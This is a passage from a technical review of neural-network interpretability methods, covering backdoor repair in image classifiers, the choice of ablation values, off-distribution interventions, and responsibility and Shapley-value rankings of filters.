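Even so, a successful repair is weak evidence that the repaired neurons caused the fault. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this inference on attention heads, which are components of language models. With a simple editing method, editing the heads thought to control truthfulness worked much better than editing 16 random heads. With the best possible edits, random heads often worked just as well, so the first result depended on the editing method. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME, a method for changing facts stored in a language model, loses only a little performance without its causal localisation step, although random selection did weaken the paper's own method. A stronger search might also remove CARE's backdoors by changing randomly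 chosen neurons. The ranking would still be useful for making repairs quickly, but a successful repair would not show where the fault was.

### Causal repair on larger networks

In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) review CARE and a successor called CCBR, which traces faults with counterfactuals and searches for weights that balance several goals. They list heavy computation and lost accuracy among the main difficulties, and note that researchers have no standard benchmark for comparing such repairs.

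Sun, Chen and colleagues provide one comparison by running CARE against three kinds of backdoor on each of three networks:

| Network | Reduction in attack success | Relative change in accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 98%, 98%, 98% | −13.4% to +1.6% | 8 minutes |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 100%, 83%, 100% | −5.9% to −1.4% | 10 minutes |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 0%, 2%, 1% | −2.7% to −1.7% | 11 hours |

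CARE works well on the first two networks but fails almost completely on the third, which processes much larger images. Most of the 11 hours went into ranking the neurons, since each neuron needs its own set of runs. SHARPEN took about three minutes on the same network and reduced attack success by 87% to 100%, so a repair was possible. Its advantage over CARE may come from the ranking, the search method or the clean copy, and the comparison doesn't separate these.

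CARE is even less effective against ordinary mistakes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on five datasets, with separate images for repair and for the final test. On an ImageNet network with 71.70% accuracy, CARE ran for 65 hours and left the accuracy unchanged. On a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.22% to 86.03%.

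Other methods that edit selected neurons also did poorly. On average they corrected 7.3% of a network's mistakes and reduced its accuracy by a relative 1.0%, while methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected 14.8% and raised accuracy by 0.2%. You and colleagues suggest that changing individual neurons disrupts how they work together. A backdoor is a single rule that an attacker has added to a working network, so changing a few neurons may be enough to block it. Ordinary mistakes probably have many different causes, so there may be no small set of neurons responsible for all of them.

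## What value to put in place of a removed filter

The next layer still has weights for a removed filter's feature map and must multiply them by something, so the researcher has to choose replacement values before running the network. This choice can change the filters' ranking.

In the four-image example, where the score 2a + b must exceed 2, filter a has a mean of 1.375 and filter b has a mean of 1.5. Five possible replacements cost the following accuracy, in percentage points:

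| Replacement | Loss without a | Loss without b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 25 |
| Mean over the four images | 0 | 25 |
| Value from an image drawn at random | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Half the filter's own value | 50 | 25 |
| Constant that costs the least accuracy | 0 | 0 |

Setting a removed filter to its mean instead of zero reverses the ranking. At its mean, filter a adds 2.75 to every score, which is enough for a right answer whatever b is. Filter b adds only 1.5 at its mean, so image 4, where a is 0, scores too low for a right answer.

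The reversal also depends on ranking the filters by the number of right answers. If they are ranked by the mean squared change in the score instead, filter a comes first whether the replacement value is zero (10.25 against 4.5) or the mean (2.69 against 2.25).

### What each replacement measures

Setting a filter's output to zero tests how the network performs when the filter passes nothing on. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes one way to do this, by setting a unit's weights and bias to zero. Deleting a filter to shrink a network has the same effect, so zero is the right value for predicting accuracy after deletion and before retraining.

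But zero may not be neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which ablates parts of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with the mean. After a ReLU, zero is at least a value a filter can output. If a filter responds to nearly every image, however, the later layers have learned weights and biases that suit its usual response, and setting it to zero removes that response along with the information about the particular image.

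Replacing a filter's output with its mean keeps the usual response and removes only the variation between images, so it measures how much the network relies on that variation. A filter with the same map for every image would have an importance of zero, even if deleting it ruined the network. The mean can also be a value that the filter never outputs, as with filter b, which always outputs 0 or 3.

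A removed filter's response can be replaced with its response to another image, which is always a value the filter really produces. This measures how much it matters that the response belongs to the current image, but it can introduce false evidence, such as a response to wheels in a photograph of a cat. Kousar and Zia tried this on the 12 blocks of their smallest MambaVision model and got almost the same ranking as with the mean (rank correlation 0.96). Using values from another image did significantly more damage than using the mean in seven blocks and significantly less in none. They expected the greater damage because two random values typically differ by about √2 times as much as one value differs from the mean.

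Attenuation multiplies the filter's map by a number between 0 and 1, as Ahmad and colleagues did with groups of weights. This preserves the pattern in the map, so attenuation measures how sensitive the network is to the strength of the filter's response. In the four-image example, halving either filter reduces performance as much as zeroing it, but weakening either by 30% does not reduce it.

Experiments on real networks do not consistently favour either zero or the mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing a unit at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero, and so used zero throughout. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that the less damaging value varied with the layer, the dataset and the training method. Zero did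 less damage in networks trained with dropout, which makes sense because dropout sets units to zero during training.

Zero can also do far more damage than any plausible replacement. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the register tokens after every block of a small DINOv3 network and measured how well a simple classifier could use its output:

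| Replacement for the registers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Zero | 25.4% |
| Mean | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% |

The results with replacements other than zero show that the classifier needs plausible values in the registers, but not the values that belong to the image, whereas zeroing alone would suggest that the registers hold information essential for classification. But when Parodi and colleagues used the mean for the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

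### The constant that hurts least

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done without any information from the component. They say a replacement can do harm through deletion, which removes information about the input, or through spoofing, which inserts false information.

Suppose a model assigns class probabilities (1, 0) to one input and (0, 1) to another, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the loss is infinite because the value spoofs the model into giving the wrong answer with certainty.

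To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the model's normal output for input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss. The target is the model's own prediction, not the correct label. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses of different constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. For squared error, the best constant is the component's mean when the later computation is linear in the component, with coefficients independent of it. In a strongly non-linear network, the mean can be much worse than the best constant.

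Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences it had to complete with the right name. As a reference, they used a counterfactual replacement, which is the component's value on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
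| Value from another input | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

The optimal constant's loss is low by construction, so the correlation is better evidence that the constant ranks components sensibly. Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss under the other three replacements to spoofing.

A constant fitted to a narrow set of images can itself push the network toward the correct answer. All four images in the example need a score above 2, so fixing a at any value above 1, or b at any value above 2, gets every image right. Both filters then appear unimportant. The same could happen if a filter's importance for "wolf" were measured using only pictures of wolves. Using images from several classes makes this harder, because no constant can favour the correct class on every image.

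### Combinations that no image produces

A replacement value can be realistic by itself but unrealistic in combination with the other activations. Zeroing filter a on images 1 and 2 gives a = 0 and b = 0, a combination that none of the four images produces. This combination accounts for the entire 50-point drop in accuracy from zeroing a. If no other image produces it either, the drop measures how the model behaves in a state that never occurs in normal use.

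Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first activation from one image with the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, √2 from its centre. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, in which each activation can vary independently of the others. Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions in language models move activations from their natural distribution.

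Some departures are harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing downstream. The same can be true if later layers respond only to an activation's sign and the sign stays the same. But whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim, since changing the two activations would still affect a claim about the separate terms of the sum.

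Other departures mislead. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units that answers "class A" when the sum of their outputs is positive. They then add the average difference between the two classes to the activations of class B inputs, which feed the three units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
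| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both shifted inputs as class A, as a researcher would hope. But it classifies the first through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the correct result does not show how the network normally recognises class A. A shift can also have effects only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same shift produces a third class when another input is high enough, although that input would not produce the third class by itself.

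Grant and colleagues propose a way to keep altered activations close to natural ones, for methods that learn which directions in the activations to alter. During learning, they penalize the distance between the altered activations and the average of natural activations with the same intended properties. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without making the interventions less successful. In an artificial task, the departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes not used to learn them. The penalty reduces both harmless and misleading departures, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. It can't be applied directly to zeroing a given filter, because that involves no learned direction.

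Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to detect the misleading cases. They planted pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. Distance from natural activations at the altered layer was a poor way to detect this reliance. On a pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

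A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test detected the planted pathways well when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In one deliberately restricted search on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. The same test could be run on an image classifier by restricting the filters after the ablated one.

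### Moving the input instead

Bleher's method of changing the input, coherent counterfactual ablation, avoids impossible combinations and proceeds in small steps. At each step, it finds the smallest change to the input that lowers all the chosen neurons that are still active at the same rate, or the closest approximation if no change does so exactly. Progress runs from 0 to 1:

s = 1 − (current total activation of the chosen neurons) / (original total).

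If three neurons output ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(x + y), their outputs at x = 2 and y = 1 are 2, 1 and 3. Setting the third output to zero directly gives 2, 1 and 0, which no input can produce. Bleher's method instead lowers x and y equally until their sum is zero, at x = 0.5 and y = −0.5. The outputs are then 0.5, 0 and 0.

The result is attainable, but the first two neurons have changed as well. Any of the three could have caused a fall in the class score, so this method does not isolate one filter's contribution. In Bleher's hand-built networks, which sort points into the four quadrants of a plane, the links that appear early in the suppression follow the designed computation, while those that appear later reflect the input's movement towards a neighbouring quadrant. Partial suppression may therefore be more informative than full ablation.

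"Attainable" means only that some input produces the activations. If the input is a photograph, the smallest pixel change that silences a filter may not produce a realistic image. Bleher tested the method only on networks with two inputs and seven or eight internal neurons. The path can also get stuck where neurons switch on or off, even if a fully suppressed state exists elsewhere.

### Unusual interventions as facts about the computation

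Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that there is no general need to avoid unusual combinations, because an intervention is supposed to break the usual dependences between variables. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary inputs that are always equal in the data. If a method keeps x₂ = 1 and fills in x₁ with the value that normally accompanies it, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, so x₂ gets credit even though the function doesn't depend on it. Drawing x₁ independently leaves the expected output at 0.5 and correctly gives x₂ no credit, even though half the resulting pairs never occur in the data.

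*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the opposing case, using the example of a model trained on x₁, x₂ and their product x₃. Changing only x₁ creates inputs in which x₃ no longer equals x₁x₂. The model has learned little about such inputs, so its response to them may not help explain its normal predictions.

The same disagreement arose over activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns of an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention on a combination of neurons succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. A toy network from this debate has three hidden units with outputs x, 0 and x, and output weights 0, 2 and 1, so it returns x. For x = 1, the hidden units output (1, 0, 1). If a researcher replaces their component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run with x = 5, the units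 become (3, 2, 1) and the network returns 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the expected answer, but it depends on the middle unit, which is zero for every natural input.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks work. They show that the proposed test for illusions also rejects an intervention on the third unit alone, even though that unit does carry the signal. They also consider the evidence from language models weak, because the interventions at the disputed locations produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

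Checking that an intervention is not too large does not rule out creating a state that no input produces. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that an edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two natural states. In the toy network, the edit has length 2.8 and the full difference 5.7, yet the edit activates the middle unit, which is zero on every input. Replacing whole units with their values from another input avoids the problem in this network, because the middle unit's replacement value is always zero.

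Both views are right, but about different claims. Setting a filter's output to zero shows an engineer who plans to delete it what the altered network will do, even if the resulting activations are strange. For someone studying the computation itself, the effect of the chosen replacement is also a real causal effect. But a claim that the network normally relies on a filter to recognise cats is about ordinary images, so it needs evidence that the effect persists under other plausible replacements and does not depend on pathways that ordinary images leave inactive.

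## Filters that can stand in for one another: responsibility and Shapley values

Whatever the replacement value, removing filters one at a time can understate their importance when two filters can do the same job. On the third image of the four-image example, the score is 3 without filter a and 4 without filter b. Both scores are above 2, so the answer stays right. Without both filters, the score is 0 and the answer is wrong. One-at-a-time removal therefore gives each filter an importance of zero on this image, although the right answer requires at least one of them.

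Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Experiments that change one component at a time systematically miss such causes. To find them, a researcher has to remove filters in combination and then divide the joint effect among them. Responsibility, from the theory of actual causation, and the Shapley value, from game theory, do this in different ways.

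### Actual causes and responsibility

By the simplest test of causation, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an election to show where this test fails. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote makes no difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes counts as a cause.

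Chockler and Halpern build on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that lets the analyst change other variables first. In a structural causal model with known exogenous values, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. Some setting of a group W of other variables makes the outcome depend on X. With W at that setting, the outcome disappears when X changes and remains when X keeps the value x. It must also remain if the analyst puts any of the variables outside W back to their original values.
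3. X includes no unnecessary variables.

In the 11–0 election, each vote is an actual cause of the win. For any one vote, the analyst can switch five of the others, which makes the result 6–5 and the chosen vote decisive.

The last part of condition 2 distinguishes a cause from an unused backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Suzy's throw is still an actual cause, because the bottle survives if she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit it. Billy's throw can make a difference only if the analyst cancels Suzy's. But if the analyst then resets "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to its original value, false, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the condition.

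Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on X. If X is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. A voter has responsibility 1/6 for an 11–0 victory and 1 for a 6–5 victory.

For filters, the relevant change is switching them off. On image 3, filter a becomes decisive once b is off, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of b. The other images have only one active filter each:

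| Image | Responsibility of a | Responsibility of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.375 |

One-at-a-time removal gave 0.5 and 0.25. Each filter gains 0.125, its half of image 3.

The averages are also an example of what Chockler and Halpern call blame, the expected responsibility over all the situations that an agent considers possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. For someone who knows only that the next image is equally likely to be any of the four, filter a's blame for a right answer is 0.625.

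Responsibility also measures redundancy. If no filter has a responsibility above 1/3 for a prediction, removing any two filters leaves the prediction unchanged. Removing a single filter changes the prediction if that filter has responsibility 1.

### CexCNN

In *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Debbi (2021) applied these concepts to image classifiers with a method called CexCNN, which treats filters as possible actual causes of a decision. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, CexCNN gives each filter a responsibility, which serves as its weight for the class, then projects these weights back onto the image to compute the blame of each region. The regions with the most blame are the explanation, according to *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023).

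The projection uses class activation mapping, according to Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*. This technique multiplies each feature map in a layer by its filter's weight, adds the results, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image:

heatmap = Σᵢ Rᵢ Mᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the weight of filter i and Mᵢ is its map. A region scores highly if filters with large weights respond strongly there. CexCNN's use of "blame" differs from Chockler and Halpern's, however. Once the image is known, a deterministic network leaves no uncertainty to average over, so a filter's blame would simply equal its responsibility.

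Debbi tested CexCNN on several architectures and datasets and reports that it can locate the image features behind a decision. Debbi also proposes using it to compress networks by pruning the less important filters.

CexCNN probably does not search over sets of filters, which true responsibility requires. In a later paper on the same approach, *CausAdv* (2024), Debbi counts a filter as causal if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class while all other filters stay unchanged. The size of the drop is the filter's "counterfactual information". This measures the effect of removing one filter at a time, with no k and no search over sets. If CexCNN's weights come from the same test, they can understate the importance of filters that can stand in for one another, and pruning two such filters together would do far more damage than their weights suggest.

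Using a probability instead of a right-or-wrong answer helps somewhat. Suppose the example's classifier converts its score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2−s)). On image 3 this gives:

| Filters on | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 | 0.993 |
| b only | 3 | 0.731 |
| a only | 4 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.119 |

Removing filter a lowers the probability by 0.262 and removing filter b lowers it by 0.112, so both now count as causal. But these drops add up to 0.374, less than half of the 0.874 drop from removing both filters together.

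When the score is very high, removing a filter no longer changes even the probability. Debbi measured how much the probability dropped after removing each filter in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The test images included adversarial examples, which have barely visible changes that make a network choose the wrong class. For one attack, the basic iterative method, removing a filter never lowered the probability. Debbi interprets this as a complete absence of causal features and uses it to detect the attack with a 100% success rate.

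This works as a detector, but the network cannot have chosen the class without its filters. A likelier explanation is that the attack raises the class score so far above the others that removing any single filter makes no difference. When Debbi doubled the permitted size of the changes in a related attack, nearly all the drops also fell to zero, as this explanation predicts. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, some filters would still count as causes, provided that switching off enough of them together changes the answer.

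### Shapley values

The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are n filters, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the filters in the set S are on. The share of filter i is

ψᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum covers every set S that excludes i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The same number comes from switching all the filters off one after another in a random order, crediting each filter with the loss at its turn, and averaging over all orders.

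On image 3, the filters can be switched off in two orders. If a is switched off first, nothing changes until b is also switched off, so b gets all the credit. If b is switched off first, a gets all the credit, so each filter's share is 1/2. On the other images, the one active filter gets all the credit, and the averages are again 0.625 for a and 0.375 for b. They add up to 1, which is the full difference in accuracy between having both filters on and both off. The losses from switching off each filter alone add up to only 0.75.

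In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) justify the formula by its properties. A filter that never changes a set's performance gets zero, and two filters that are interchangeable in every set get equal shares. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, the shares add up in the same way. This makes averaging over images legitimate, and it would also let several hospitals compute shares on their own private data and combine only the results. The Shapley value is the only formula that has these three properties and whose shares add up to the total.

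The performance measure V can be something other than accuracy. If V is the mean score in the example, the shares are 2.75 for a and 1.5 for b. These match the drops from removing one filter at a time, because the score is a plain sum. The two filters are redundant only for whether the answer is right or wrong. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the 32 face images that a generator network produces as V.

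Shapley values still depend on the replacement value. If we replace removed filters with the mean, the example's answers are right even with both filters off, so the two Shapley values sum to zero. Filter a gets −0.125 and filter b gets +0.125, which reverses the ranking.

### Where the two measures disagree

When any one of m filters is enough for the right answer, responsibility and the Shapley value both give each of them 1/m. The four-image example contains only such cases, with m equal to 1 or 2, so the two measures agree. In other cases they differ:

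| Case | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters, both necessary | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Three active filters, any two sufficient | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| An active filter and a later filter that responds only when the first is off | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The last row is the network version of the Suzy and Billy example. The Shapley value depends only on how well each set of filters performs, and either filter alone gives the right answer, so both get the same value. Responsibility also depends on what each filter did on this image. The active filter's responsibility is 1 only if the analyst may hold the backup at zero while the active filter is off. Chockler and Halpern recognise that this combination can be unreasonable, since it contradicts how the backup works. Excluding it lowers the active filter's responsibility to 1/2.

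The two measures can also rank filters differently. Suppose one image needs filters c, d and e together, and another needs either f or g. Averaged over the two images, c has a higher responsibility than f (0.5 versus 0.25) but a lower Shapley value (1/6 versus 1/4).

Xuan and colleagues object that responsibility counts how many causes must change and ignores how much the output changes. A filter that takes the class probability from 0.51 to 0.49 and one that takes it from 0.99 to 0.01 both have responsibility 1 if each reverses the answer. Shapley values based on probabilities reflect this difference, so they are better suited to ranking filters by the size of their contribution. Responsibility is more useful for finding how many filters must fail before a particular answer changes.

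### Neuron Shapley on ImageNet

Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They remove a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images, and they leave the weights unchanged. With 17,216 filters, the number of possible sets has more than 5,000 digits, so they estimate the shares by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the filters.
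2. Remove the filters in that order, and credit each one with the loss of accuracy at its turn.
3. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, treat the network as dead and credit the remaining filters with zero.
4. Repeat with new orders, averaging each filter's credits and keeping a confidence interval for its share.
5. Stop sampling a filter when its interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-largest share, and finish when this is true of every filter.

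The last step saves computation because the aim is to find the top 100 filters, not to measure every share precisely. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it cut the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters. The estimates stayed close to those of the slower method, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

Stopping once the network had failed cut the computation by nearly another factor of ten. This suggests that a network typically fails after losing about a tenth of its filters in random order. If so, nearly all the credit comes from networks that still have at least 90% of their filters, and we can learn little from the shares about how small groups of filters perform alone.

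On separate test images, removing the top-ranked filters from Inception-v3 had these effects:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 random filters | No change |

Removing the top 30 filters reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Reducing it that far with neuron conductance, a method based on derivatives, required removing about twice as many.

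Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with one-at-a-time removal on four ImageNet classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell). They set V to the accuracy on one class and excluded the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more effectively than removing those chosen by one-at-a-time losses or by the other methods they tried, and left overall accuracy intact. Considering filters in combination therefore improved the selection, although the test somewhat favours Shapley values because it removes many filters at once, and Shapley values measure each filter's effect when others are already missing.

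Negative shares can identify harmful filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify faces by gender and tested it on a set balanced by gender and race, where it classified only 54.7% of black women correctly. After they removed the filters with the most negative shares, accuracy rose to 81.9% for black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% for the whole set. They used this set both to compute the shares and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new faces may be smaller.

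A filter can have a small share even when its job is important. If any one of 100 filters is enough for a right answer, each gets a share of only 1/100, yet removing all 100 makes the answer wrong. Ghorbani and Zou saw signs of this when they trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages redundancy. Its shares were closer to zero, and its performance suffered less when its top filters were removed, although removing the top 30 still ruined it.

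### The cost of searching over sets

A layer with 512 filters has 2⁵¹² ≈ 10¹⁵⁴ sets of filters. A search for responsibility can start with small sets and stop at the first one that changes the network's answer, so it doesn't always have to test them all. Testing every set of up to three filters on one image takes about 22 million forward passes and finds every filter with a responsibility of at least 1/3. Including sets of four would take more than 100 times as many passes.

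Computing a filter's responsibility remains difficult in theory. Chockler and Halpern reduce the problem to a few yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a way to make this filter decisive by changing at most k others?". For 512 filters, about ten such questions are enough, since each halves the range of possible values for k. But even when variables are only on or off, no known algorithm answers such questions quickly in every case. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) also describes responsibility as intractable in the binary case.

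Sampling makes Shapley values feasible to estimate, but the process is still slow. Taking 10,000 samples for each of SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters requires about 30 million accuracy measurements, before any savings from stopping early, and each measurement needs a batch of images. One-at-a-time removal needs only 2,976 measurements. The number of samples grows quickly with the precision required. If a filter's credit varies between orders with a standard deviation of one percentage point, estimating its Shapley value with a standard error of 0.01 points takes 10,000 orders.

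Analysing fewer parts also saves computation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* describes a 2021 method that masks superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels) and ranks them by responsibility using a greedy search. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used a tool called ReX, which also maps responsibility over the image, to reduce the explanation of a ladybird photograph to less than 1% of the image's area.

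Xuan and colleagues instead preselect filters in one layer and estimate Shapley values only among those. They do this separately for two measures. Necessity is the relative drop in the class probability when a set of filters is off, and sufficiency is the share of the probability that remains when only that set is on. With the probabilities above for image 3, the results are:

| Filter | Necessity | Sufficiency |
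|---|---|---|
| a | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| b | 0.11 | 0.74 |

Each filter is nearly sufficient but not very necessary, as is typical of redundant filters. But the preselection can reintroduce the original problem, because Xuan and colleagues choose filters by their individual scores and give all the others a value of zero. Two filters that can fully replace each other may therefore both drop out of the necessity ranking before the method tests any combination, though the sufficiency ranking could still include them.

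### Compensation by later layers

Filters in different layers can also compensate for one another. When an early filter is turned off, later filters receive different inputs, and their changed responses may restore part of the output. Researchers who study language models call this self-repair.

Kousar and Zia tested whether blocks in image classifiers can stand in for one another by removing them in pairs. In their smallest MambaVision model, removing both blocks reduced accuracy by significantly more than the sum of their separate losses for nine of the 66 pairs. The two blocks in each of these nine pairs were of the same type, and in seven of the pairs they were adjacent.

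The controls suggest a simpler explanation for most of this apparent compensation. Kousar and Zia repeated their shuffled control on the four strongest pairs, using the same shuffle in both blocks so that the two disturbances stayed aligned. Together, the two shuffles caused a loss 1.33 to 1.69 times the sum of their separate losses, compared with 1.44 to 2.26 times for the real removals. Only one pair clearly exceeded its control, by 0.84 percentage points. For the other three, two disturbances that push in the same direction explain nearly all the excess loss.

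The much larger excess from removing all the blocks of one type did remain after this control. For the six attention blocks, which combine information from different parts of the image, the real removal caused a drop that was 12.8 points larger. The blocks therefore seem to compensate for one another as a group, and tests of pairs reveal little of this.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair often involves no change in how the later components work. Suppose filter A adds 4 to a class score, and a later filter C subtracts a quarter of whatever A adds. Together they contribute 3. Switching A off lowers the score by only 3, because C's subtraction disappears too. C follows the same equation as before, even though it seems to have made up for part of the loss.

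They tested this in four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu varied this signal by a factor λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it, and measured the contribution of later components at each setting. If a component is a backup that switches on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it is a constant counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line:

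E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the contributions at λ = ±½. The sampled components all have weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other components. The same experiment would work on an image classifier by weakening a filter's map in steps and recording how later filters respond.

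Compensation also makes "the effect of a filter" ambiguous. In the example with filters A and C, switching A off and letting C respond gives an effect of 3, which is the number to use when predicting the altered network's output. Switching A off while holding C at its normal value gives 4, which is A's own contribution. The Shapley value averages a filter's contributions with the other filter on and off, giving 3.5 for A and −0.5 for C.

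A filter can affect the next layer without affecting the output. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker's life. Each step in a chain can cause the next without the first step affecting the last, so a test that measures only the output can miss steps in the computation.

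Mueller found such steps in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis of features that affect the model's choice of the next number had found one that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

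## What the rankings have shown about filters

Removing one filter from a trained image classifier usually changes overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it can lower accuracy on a single class by tens of points. Researchers noticed the small overall effects first, when they asked whether a filter that responds mainly to one class matters more than one that responds to many.

### Do class-selective filters matter more?

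Morcos and colleagues averaged each feature map to a single number per image and then took the mean for each class. They defined a filter's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the mean response to the class with the strongest response and μ_rest is the mean response to all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A filter that responds to only one class scores 1.

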